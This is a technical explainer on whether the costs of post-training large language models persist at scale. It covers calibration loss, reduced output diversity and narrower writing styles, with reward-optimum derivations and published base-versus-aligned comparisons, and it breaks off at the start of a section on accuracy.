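# Alignment costs that persist in the largest language models: calibration, output variety and creative writing

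## The claim that alignment costs vanish with size, and what would count against it

A large language model is a neural network first trained on an enormous body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, even when that text is a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which OpenAI's base model GPT-3, asked what a list in a short program was for, produced four multiple-choice options without answering the question.

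Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. The result is called an aligned, instruct, chat or post-trained model. Post-training makes a model far more useful, but it can also damage abilities the base model had, which researchers call an alignment tax. Experiments in 2021 and 2022 suggested that this damage occurs only in small models. Researchers have since proposed three counterexamples: aligned models may be worse at judging how reliable their own answers are, give less varied answers to the same request, and write in a narrower range of styles.

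### How a base model becomes an assistant

Most post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model trains on good answers to a collection of prompts, written by people or another model, much as it trained on web pages. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this in 2022.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For InstructGPT, the aligned version of GPT-3, paid labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the language model to favor high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

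Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a reward model, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, instead of on human preferences. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, with over 900,000 prompts in the SFT stage alone. A training run's recipe is its data, methods and settings.

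### The results of 2021 and 2022

In an early test across model sizes, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of alignment without RLHF. The researchers gave models a long prompt designed to bring out helpful, honest and harmless replies, or trained them to behave as if that prompt were there. On programming tests, the small models lost accuracy, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, the usual measure of its size) gained a little. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models of every size lost a small and roughly equal amount. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then tested RLHF itself in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether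 alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models. Models below about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks. At 13 and 52 billion, the aligned models beat their base models when the prompt held no worked examples and matched them when it did, with a trivia test as the one exception.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, still reports that the alignment tax shrinks with scale, citing these same two papers, and Canale's table of published trends includes no case of the tax growing. Canale also notes that most evidence on how alignment changes with scale comes from two to five model sizes, or from a mix of unrelated model families. Bai and colleagues noted that their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the largest models best.

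### What an accuracy score leaves out

All of those benchmarks scored single correct answers, and such a score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. Suppose a base model puts 60% of its probability on option B and spreads the rest over A, C and D, while the aligned model puts 99% on B. Both get the same score, even though the aligned model is far more certain and, over repeated tries, would almost never choose another option.

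Bai and colleagues knew of this narrowing. They wrote that reinforcement learning typically leaves "much narrower, lower-entropy output distributions", entropy being a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. When they collected new training conversations, they ran several versions of the model at once to keep the data varied. They also tested programming with pass@k, which rewards variety because it counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts works, so a model that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from extra tries. After a search for the best sampling settings for each model, their 52-billion-parameter RLHF model beat its base model at every *k* they tried, up to 100, although a base model with a few examples in its prompt did slightly better still. This is real evidence against a loss of useful variety, but only for code and at one model size.

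**Calibration** is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Among the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a number the model writes out on request. Researchers usually summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *n* answers into *M* groups of similar confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each distance by the group's share of the answers:

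$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here is an invented case with 100 answers in three groups.

| Answers in group | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 30 | 60% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.08, where zero is perfect. Over all 100 answers, the average confidence is 73% and the accuracy is 71%. Comparing only these two figures would miss most of the error, because overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in another. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

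**Temperature** is a setting that whoever runs the model can change without retraining it. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, these become about 94% and 6% at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. Post-training can look much like a lower temperature. Bai and colleagues found, for instance, that the gender biases of their large RLHF models closely resembled those of ordinary language models at a reduced temperature.

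**Diversity** is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt many times. For short answers, it can be measured by counting the different ones. If 100 requests for the name of a city produce 60 different cities from a base model and 5 from its aligned version, the count has fallen by 55. A fall that large is a diversity collapse, which many papers call "mode collapse". Stories and essays need a measure of how similar two texts are in wording or meaning. Temperature complicates all these comparisons. For their published sample texts, Ouyang and colleagues ran InstructGPT at a temperature of 1 and GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 performs poorly at high temperatures. Some of a base model's variety at temperature 1 may therefore consist of bad answers, and losing those does no harm.

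### A tax is a difference, and it has a slope

For a measure *S* on which higher is better, the alignment tax at model size *N* is

$$\mathrm{Tax}(N) = S_{\text{base}}(N) - S_{\text{aligned}}(N)$$

The alignment tax is the base model's score minus the aligned model's score, so a positive tax means the aligned model does worse. For expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, the tax is the aligned model's score minus the base model's. The level is the aligned model's score on its own.

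An aligned model's score can rise with size even as the alignment tax, the gap between its score and the base model's, grows. Suppose a small base model scores 50 and its aligned version 45, while a large base model scores 90 and its aligned version 75. The aligned score rises by 30 points from the small model to the large one, but the tax triples from 5 to 15. Someone who tested only the aligned models would correctly report the improvement but miss the growing tax.

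Something close to this happened with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported scores for GPT-3 and its aligned versions at three sizes, so the tax can be calculated by subtraction. The figures below are for prompts without worked examples and for the main InstructGPT recipe, which mixes PPO with further training on the original training text to limit such losses.

| Test | | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
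|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | base → aligned | 17.7 → 14.7 | 20.0 → 10.6 | 27.5 → 15.2 |
| | tax | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| French-to-English translation | base → aligned | 30.7 → 25.8 | 35.0 → 30.4 | 38.9 → 34.3 |
| | tax | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | base → aligned | 54.9 → 55.2 | 67.3 → 69.0 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| | tax | −0.3 | −1.7 | −2.6 |

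On DROP, the aligned model scores slightly higher at 175 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, but the alignment tax is four times as large. On translation, the tax stays flat as models grow. On HellaSwag, alignment improves the score, and the gain grows with size. So even in 2022, on tests with reference answers, the effect of size depended on the test. It also depended on the prompt. With a few worked examples before the question, the DROP tax falls to 1.5, 0.7 and 1.9 points at the three model sizes, which suggests that much of the original loss came from how the aligned models phrased their answers, and little from weaker reading ability.

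Measuring the tax in points can also make large models look better than they are. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a more accurate model has less room for overconfidence. Take two perfectly calibrated base models, a small one that is right 40% of the time and a large one that is right 80% of the time. If post-training leaves their accuracy unchanged, overconfidence can raise their ECE by at most 0.60 and 0.20, respectively. Suppose their ECE after post-training is 0.30 and 0.10. The tax is two thirds smaller for the large model, but at both sizes it is half of the maximum. The points matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but the share of the maximum is a better guide to whether large models withstand post-training any better than small ones.

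### Telling a shrinking cost from a flat or growing one

A clean test would align base models of several sizes from one family using the same recipe, then compare each model's scores before and after alignment on the same measure, with the same prompts and sampling settings. Drops of 12, 8 and 4 points from the smallest model to the largest would mean that the alignment cost shrinks with size, and the reverse order would mean that it grows. A constant cost is harder to establish because noise can hide a trend, so the error bars have to be narrow enough to rule one out.

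Refuting the claim that a cost vanishes with size takes less evidence than supporting it, because one very large model with a clearly positive tax is enough. The calibration loss that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023 therefore matters, even though a single model size can't show how the cost changes with size.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) comes close to the clean design. It covers three open model families, each at two or three sizes between 4 and 32 billion parameters. It uses the same stories for every size in a family and measures the tax as the aligned model's gap minus the base model's gap. However, 32 billion parameters is well short of the largest open models, let alone the largest commercial ones, and extrapolating to those sizes is risky. Canale proves that when a burden is a sum of parts that each grow as a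 different power of model size, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the growth at large sizes, because the fastest-growing part does not yet dominate at small sizes.

Comparisons across model sizes should hold the training recipe fixed, because recipes differ in how much variety they remove, but this is harder than it sounds. Lambert and colleagues applied the same stages to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and released the model after each stage, which makes theirs one of the best available sets for this purpose. But their preference data include answers from the model in training, so each size had its own mixture. Their main results tables also compare the resulting models, called Tülu 3, with other aligned models and leave out the base models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, rises from 68.2% at 8 billion parameters to 83.1% at 70 billion,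 but these are scores after alignment, so anyone who wants to calculate the alignment tax has to run the base models as well. Canale would instead train each model until it reaches a fixed safety target, then measure what it has lost. Few published comparisons do this, though there is a good case for it, since the same amount of training may change a large model more or less thoroughly than a small one.

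Outsiders mostly can't run this test on the largest commercial models, because developers seldom disclose the models' sizes or release the base versions. Post-training recipes are scarcely more open. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had publicly available post-training data. Outsiders can measure such a model's performance, but to estimate its alignment tax they depend on what the developer publishes or on inference from smaller open models.

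## What theory predicts about the costs and about model size

The reward and the drift penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) together determine how a perfectly trained model would behave. We can therefore work out in theory which costs come from the objective itself and which come from biased data or imperfect training.

### How the reward reshapes a model's answers

Write π_base(*y*) for the probability that the base model gives answer *y* to some prompt, and *r*(*y*) for the reward that answer earns. Training looks for the new probabilities π that maximize

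$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. The penalty's weight is 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty. Much of the literature instead uses β for the weight itself. Developers often measure the distance from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The SFT model then replaces the base model in the formula, and the formula describes only the part of the alignment tax that the reward stage adds.

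To find the maximum, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting it into the objective cancels the base model's terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

*Z* doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and interprets it as showing that penalized reward training steers a model toward one fixed target distribution. The idea goes back at least to Korbak and colleagues (2022), who warned in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone makes the distribution collapse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same target.

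For any two answers *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}$$

Suppose the base model gives each of two answers half the time, *a* scores 0.1 more than *b*, and β is 50. The exponential factor is *e*⁵, or about 148, so the probability of *a* rises to 99.3% and that of *b* falls to 0.7%. The table shows the results for other starting probabilities and penalties.

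| Base model (*a* / *b*) | Reward of *a* minus reward of *b* | β | Optimum (*a* / *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.1 | 10 | 73% / 27% |
| 50% / 50% | 0.1 | 50 | 99.3% / 0.7% |
| 75% / 25% | 0 | any | 75% / 25% |
| 75% / 25% | −0.1 | 11 | 50% / 50% |
| 75% / 25% | −0.1 | 50 | 2% / 98% |

When two answers earn equal rewards, the model keeps the base model's proportions between them at any penalty weight β, because the objective does not reward variety. If those proportions are uneven, training can equalize them only when the rarer answer earns a higher reward, by a specific amount that depends on β. With a weaker penalty, the same difference in reward makes the originally rarer answer dominate.

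Small reward gaps arise easily. A standard reward model converts a split among raters into a gap equal to the logarithm of the odds. If 52% of raters prefer *a* to *b*, the gap is log(52/48), or 0.08, and at a β of 50 an even split between *a* and *b* in the model's output becomes 98% to 2%. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, warn of this amplification, in which a slight majority among raters becomes a strong preference in the model.

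### Whether the objective specifies collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a narrow model is often the correct solution to the problem developers pose, even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimization. They call a solution diverse if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and they identify two common situations in which the optimum is not diverse. The first occurs when rewards vary and the penalty is weak. At a β of 1,000, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival that was equally likely under the base model. The second occurs when all correct answers earn the same reward but the base model strongly favors one of them, and training preserves that imbalance.

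*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the base model can give keeps some probability. Both conclusions follow from the formula. But in practice, no user will ever see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

When correct answers earn equal reward, the optimum keeps the base model's relative probabilities for them, so there is no alignment tax. If the base model writes one correct proof 15 times as often as another, the optimum does too. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, should therefore preserve the variety of right answers without adding to it. Yet Dymetman cites several experiments in which models trained this way solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts.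 If the optimum is harmless, the damage must come from how training approaches it or from a failure to reach it.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the path that training takes. They look at final outcomes, such as the answer to a problem regardless of wording, and at training that maximizes average reward. In an idealized model with one adjustable number per outcome, the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes as

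$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *a*, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update. Take two right answers at 40% and 20%, with the remaining 40% on wrong ones. The average reward is 0.6, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.4, but their updates are 0.16 and 0.08. The more common answer pulls ahead even though it is no better, and its lead then increases its next update.

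Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. With right/wrong rewards, however, the advantage of a right answer equals the share of wrong answers, so the drift slows sharply as the model stops making mistakes. A KL penalty also pulls the model back toward the base model's proportions, but Sinha and colleagues stress that it opposes the pressure toward collapse without removing it, and that it needs careful tuning. Some RLVR researchers have recently advocated dropping the penalty, which leaves nothing to oppose the drift.

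They also tested the mechanism on a small grid with four equally rewarded regions. With standard training, the model put most of its probability in one region, despite a bonus for exploration. When they divided each reward by how often the outcome was currently occurring, the model found all four regions, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional version of the grid, the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

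Dymetman has a different explanation, which applies even when there is a penalty. With right/wrong rewards and a very weak penalty, the ideal target is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in their original proportions. A real network can't represent that target exactly, so training can only produce the best available approximation. In Dymetman's example, three right answers should end up at 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model keeps those proportions almost perfectly but is right only 93% of the time. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% on a single answer. The second scores higher on the training objective once β passes about 16, because the penalty is then weak enough that five points of accuracy outweigh the lost variety.

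### Why base models should be calibrated and reward-trained models need not be

In text prediction, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Overconfidence raises this loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred option on a set of two-option questions and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.673, even though the model has learned nothing new about the questions. A simple correction would therefore lower a miscalibrated model's loss.

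*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of calibration on this observation. It measures a model's confidence by sampling many answers to a question, grouping those that have the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the total. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

Their central theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such correction, based only on the model's confidence in its top answer, would lower its loss. They also prove a version for approximately calibrated models.

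To extend this result to real base models, they assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Earlier work proves only a weaker claim, about the best-fitting model in a slightly larger family. They must also show that the correction is easy to learn. This isn't obvious, because a model produces text one token at a time and would have to adjust even its first token according to the answer it is likely to reach. They prove that a small circuit added to the network could make the correction, provided the network can already estimate at each point how likely it is to end on its top answer. This doesn't prove that training would produce such a circuit. The full argument is therefore a conjecture, which they support with measurements on base and aligned models.

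The theory applies to any training that uses the text-prediction loss, including SFT, when the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but that their theory doesn't rule it out. They expect even base models to lose calibration when reasoning step by step, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working it out.

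The formula for the optimum shows how reward training can damage calibration. Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions on which option A is right 60% of the time, and the calibrated base model chooses A 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average reward is 0.2 higher than the other option's. At a β of 10, the trained model chooses A 92% of the time, though A is still right only 60% of the time. Average reward is highest when the model always chooses the option most likely to be right, but how often it chooses that option then no longer shows how likely the option is to be right.

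### Biases that enter through the preference data

So far the reward has been assumed to be accurate. Real reward models learn from human judgments, and any bias in those judgments is amplified exponentially, just as a real difference in quality is.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence. The study used pairs of identical answers, adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. On good answers, a reward model called ArmoRM rated the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For a DPO-trained model, which can serve as a reward model, the split was narrower, at 1,780 to 1,205. Both models also tended to rate the high-confidence copy higher when the answer was bad. When a bad answer with a high confidence score was paired with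 a good answer with a low one, ArmoRM rated the bad answer higher in 1,754 cases, up from 231 when neither answer had a confidence score.

That experiment concerns numbers, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied wording and found a different pattern. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedges such as "I think" −1.86. The human comparisons behind that reward model show a bias against admitting doubt. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, but they didn't favor emphatic language. Since participants in a related experiment relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, a model that stops hedging will seem confident even if it never claims to be. If the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings carried over to whole answers, even a β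 of 1 would multiply the odds against hedging by about 360.

Another bias bears directly on variety. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, best known for the prompting remedy of that name, propose that raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They treat the base model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

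leaving out a noise term. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta\, r_{\text{true}}(y)}$$

With typicality bias, training no longer preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers. If αβ is 3, two equally good answers that start at 60% and 40% end at about 84% and 16%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 has the same effect, so typicality bias would explain why Bai and colleagues' RLHF models resembled ordinary models at a reduced temperature.

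To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the more probable answer more helpful, with an α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. This is convincing evidence that raters favor more probable answers, but the size of α is harder to use. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects raters' good judgment.

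### Where model size could enter

None of these formulas contains the number of parameters, and Nakkiran and colleagues make the same point about their theory of calibration. Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect the costs to fade as models grow. But size can change the base model's probabilities, the reward gaps and β, which do appear in the formulas.

A larger base model is usually more accurate, which lowers the maximum possible overconfidence, but the same β can push the model closer to that maximum. The model that was right 60% of the time ended up 92% confident, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32 out of a possible 0.40. With the same β, a larger model that was right 90% of the time would end up almost exactly 100% confident, for an ECE of 0.10, the maximum possible at that accuracy.

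The loss of variety can also either grow or shrink with model size. On a factual question, a large base model may already put nearly all its probability on the right answer and have little variety to lose. On an open request, it may be able to produce more good answers than a small model, and so have more to lose. For example, if a small model starts with 10 usable story ideas and a large one with 40, and reward training reduces each to one, the small model loses 9 ideas and the large one loses 39.

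A bigger reward model, or one trained on more data, should make fewer random errors. That should help, because a score difference of 0.1 causes as much collapse when it comes from noise as when one answer is really better. But a better fit also reproduces the raters' biases more faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that typicality bias can remain even when the reward is estimated perfectly, and that more preference data doesn't remove it. Better reward models could therefore reduce the tax only to a floor set by the raters' biases. Zhang and colleagues' two estimates of α both use very large base models, so they don't show whether that floor changes with model size.

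Developers choose the penalty strength, and that choice may matter most. Dymetman shows that with right/wrong rewards, a developer can pick a target success rate and calculate the β that reaches it, where a higher β means a weaker penalty. To be right 95% of the time, a small model that starts at 20% needs a β of 4.3, while a large one that starts at 80% needs only 1.6. If the reward also contains an accidental gap of 0.5 between two right answers, the odds of the favored answer over the other are multiplied by almost 9 in the small model and by about 2 in the large one. On this reasoning, training every size to the same target, as Canale proposes for safety, would make the alignment tax shrink with size. Using the same β at every size would give up that advantage, and training the largest model hardest could make the tax grow with size.

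Researchers also disagree about whether language models can represent their target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues show in simulations that a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks can settle on one of them, while a flexible model reproduces both, and they class large language models as flexible. Dymetman argues that models normally fall short of the target in practice. If Dymetman is right, extra parameters should preserve variety, because a larger network can come closer to the base model's proportions among right answers. The view of GX-Chen and colleagues implies that small models are already flexible enough, and that extra parameters won't help when the target itself is narrow.

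## Calibration before and after alignment, from GPT-4 to open models of several sizes

The best-known evidence that post-training makes a very large model worse in some way comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the base version of GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. The average score on a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% for the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so measuring accuracy alone would have shown no alignment tax.

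OpenAI measured GPT-4's confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, not by asking it how sure it was. A base model's probabilities are forecasts of the text that comes next, and training on text prediction rewards accurate forecasts. After alignment, the probabilities are the chances that the assistant will give each answer, and reward training can push one of them close to 100% even when there is good reason for doubt.

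The GPT-4 result could mean that post-training destroyed the model's information about its own reliability, or that the information survives in some form other than the raw answer probabilities. If it survives, developers and users may be able to recover it without retraining the model.

### Early attempts to recover an aligned model's confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found signs that calibration survives alignment. Their work at Anthropic mostly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The models had to see lettered options to be well calibrated, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

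In a brief side experiment, they tested a model trained with the same RLHF process as Bai and colleagues' models. Its answer probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but reading them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This adjustment affects only how researchers read the probabilities, so the assistant can still generate text at its usual temperature.

The formula for the optimum of reward training shows why a single temperature can correct so much of the miscalibration. Suppose each question has two options, the base model is calibrated, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 3.

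| How often the favored option is right | Base model's confidence | After reward training | After training, read at a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 93% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 86% |

Near even odds, reward training multiplies the log odds by about 1 + β/2, and a temperature of *T* divides them by *T*. With a β of 3, the two effects cancel at a temperature of 2.5. At high confidence the correction goes slightly too far, so the last row ends at 86%. The mechanism is general, but the match with Kadavath and colleagues' temperature is a coincidence of the chosen β, because real RLHF rewards what raters like and not only correctness.

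Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix. A temperature applies the same rule to every answer. If a model gives 99% confidence to its wrong answers as often as to its right ones, lowering every 99% to 80% may make its average confidence match its accuracy, but it won't help anyone tell which answers to trust.

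In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead had the assistant write out its confidence. They needed a method that worked on commercial models, most of which didn't disclose token probabilities. For comparison, they estimated the answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. A second language model judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing and whether they were correct.

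The table gives the ECE for two of their five models. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers say they calculate ECE using squared distances, so these figures are best compared only with one another.

| Model and test | Share of ten answers | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
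|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

On the two harder tests, asking the model for a number helped only a little. Most of the gain came from asking for four possible answers with a probability for each, then using the one rated most likely. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence did not bring a similar improvement.

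They also measured how accurate the answers remain when a model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Higher scores are better, and lowering confidence equally on every question does not improve the score. With four guesses, GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA rose from 0.462 to 0.619, so its stated confidence contained information that the sampled answers lacked. On SciQ the score stayed about the same, at 0.820 and 0.815. For Llama-2-70B-Chat it fell on both TriviaQA and SciQ, although the ECE improved. Some of the apparent improvement in calibration therefore comes from lower confidence on all questions, which brings stated confidence closer to accuracy on average but makes it no more useful for identifying mistakes.

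This is good evidence that some information remains in large models after RLHF, but it is little help in estimating the size of the alignment tax. Tian and colleagues compared base and aligned versions only for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where RLHF generally worsened the answer probabilities. They did not test whether the base model would state its confidence any better.

### Base and aligned pairs at two sizes

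*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the calibration of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, which may well be true of aligned models. But both models were aligned, and without their base models the comparison can't show whether post-training did less damage to GPT-4's calibration or GPT-4 was better calibrated to begin with.

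In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and aligned versions of six open models on MMLU questions. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They ran each aligned model twice, once with a plain-text prompt, as for a base model, and once with the chat template, the formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant.

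The table shows their results for the base model and for the aligned model with the chat template, which is how most people use aligned models.

| Model | Accuracy, base → aligned | ECE, base → aligned | Added ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.199 |
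| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.143 |

Every aligned model is more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The increase in expected calibration error (ECE), measured in points, is roughly half as large in the larger Llama and Qwen3 models as in the smaller ones, and 60% smaller in the larger Gemma 3 model. Model family matters as much as size. ECE increases more in Gemma 3 27B than in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the training recipe can outweigh a threefold difference in size.

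Post-training itself causes most of the increase in ECE. Averaged over the six models, it adds 0.131 when the prompt is plain text, and the chat template adds another 0.027. The two Llama 3.1 models are exceptions, because the template adds about as much as post-training does. In the smaller model the template adds 0.049 and post-training adds 0.051, and in the larger one the template adds 0.029 and post-training adds 0.022.

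The Brier score is the average squared distance between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both accuracy and calibration, and lower is better. It worsened in all six models, from 0.171 to 0.201 in the smaller Llama and from 0.142 to 0.245 in the larger Gemma, so the harm to calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

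The sample for this test seems to be small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/285, which is what five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects would produce. With 285 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. Most of the base models may therefore be close to perfectly calibrated, and small differences between them are not meaningful. The gaps between base and aligned models are mostly too large to be chance, although the gap for the larger Llama is not far above what chance would produce.

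### How much of the fall comes from accuracy alone

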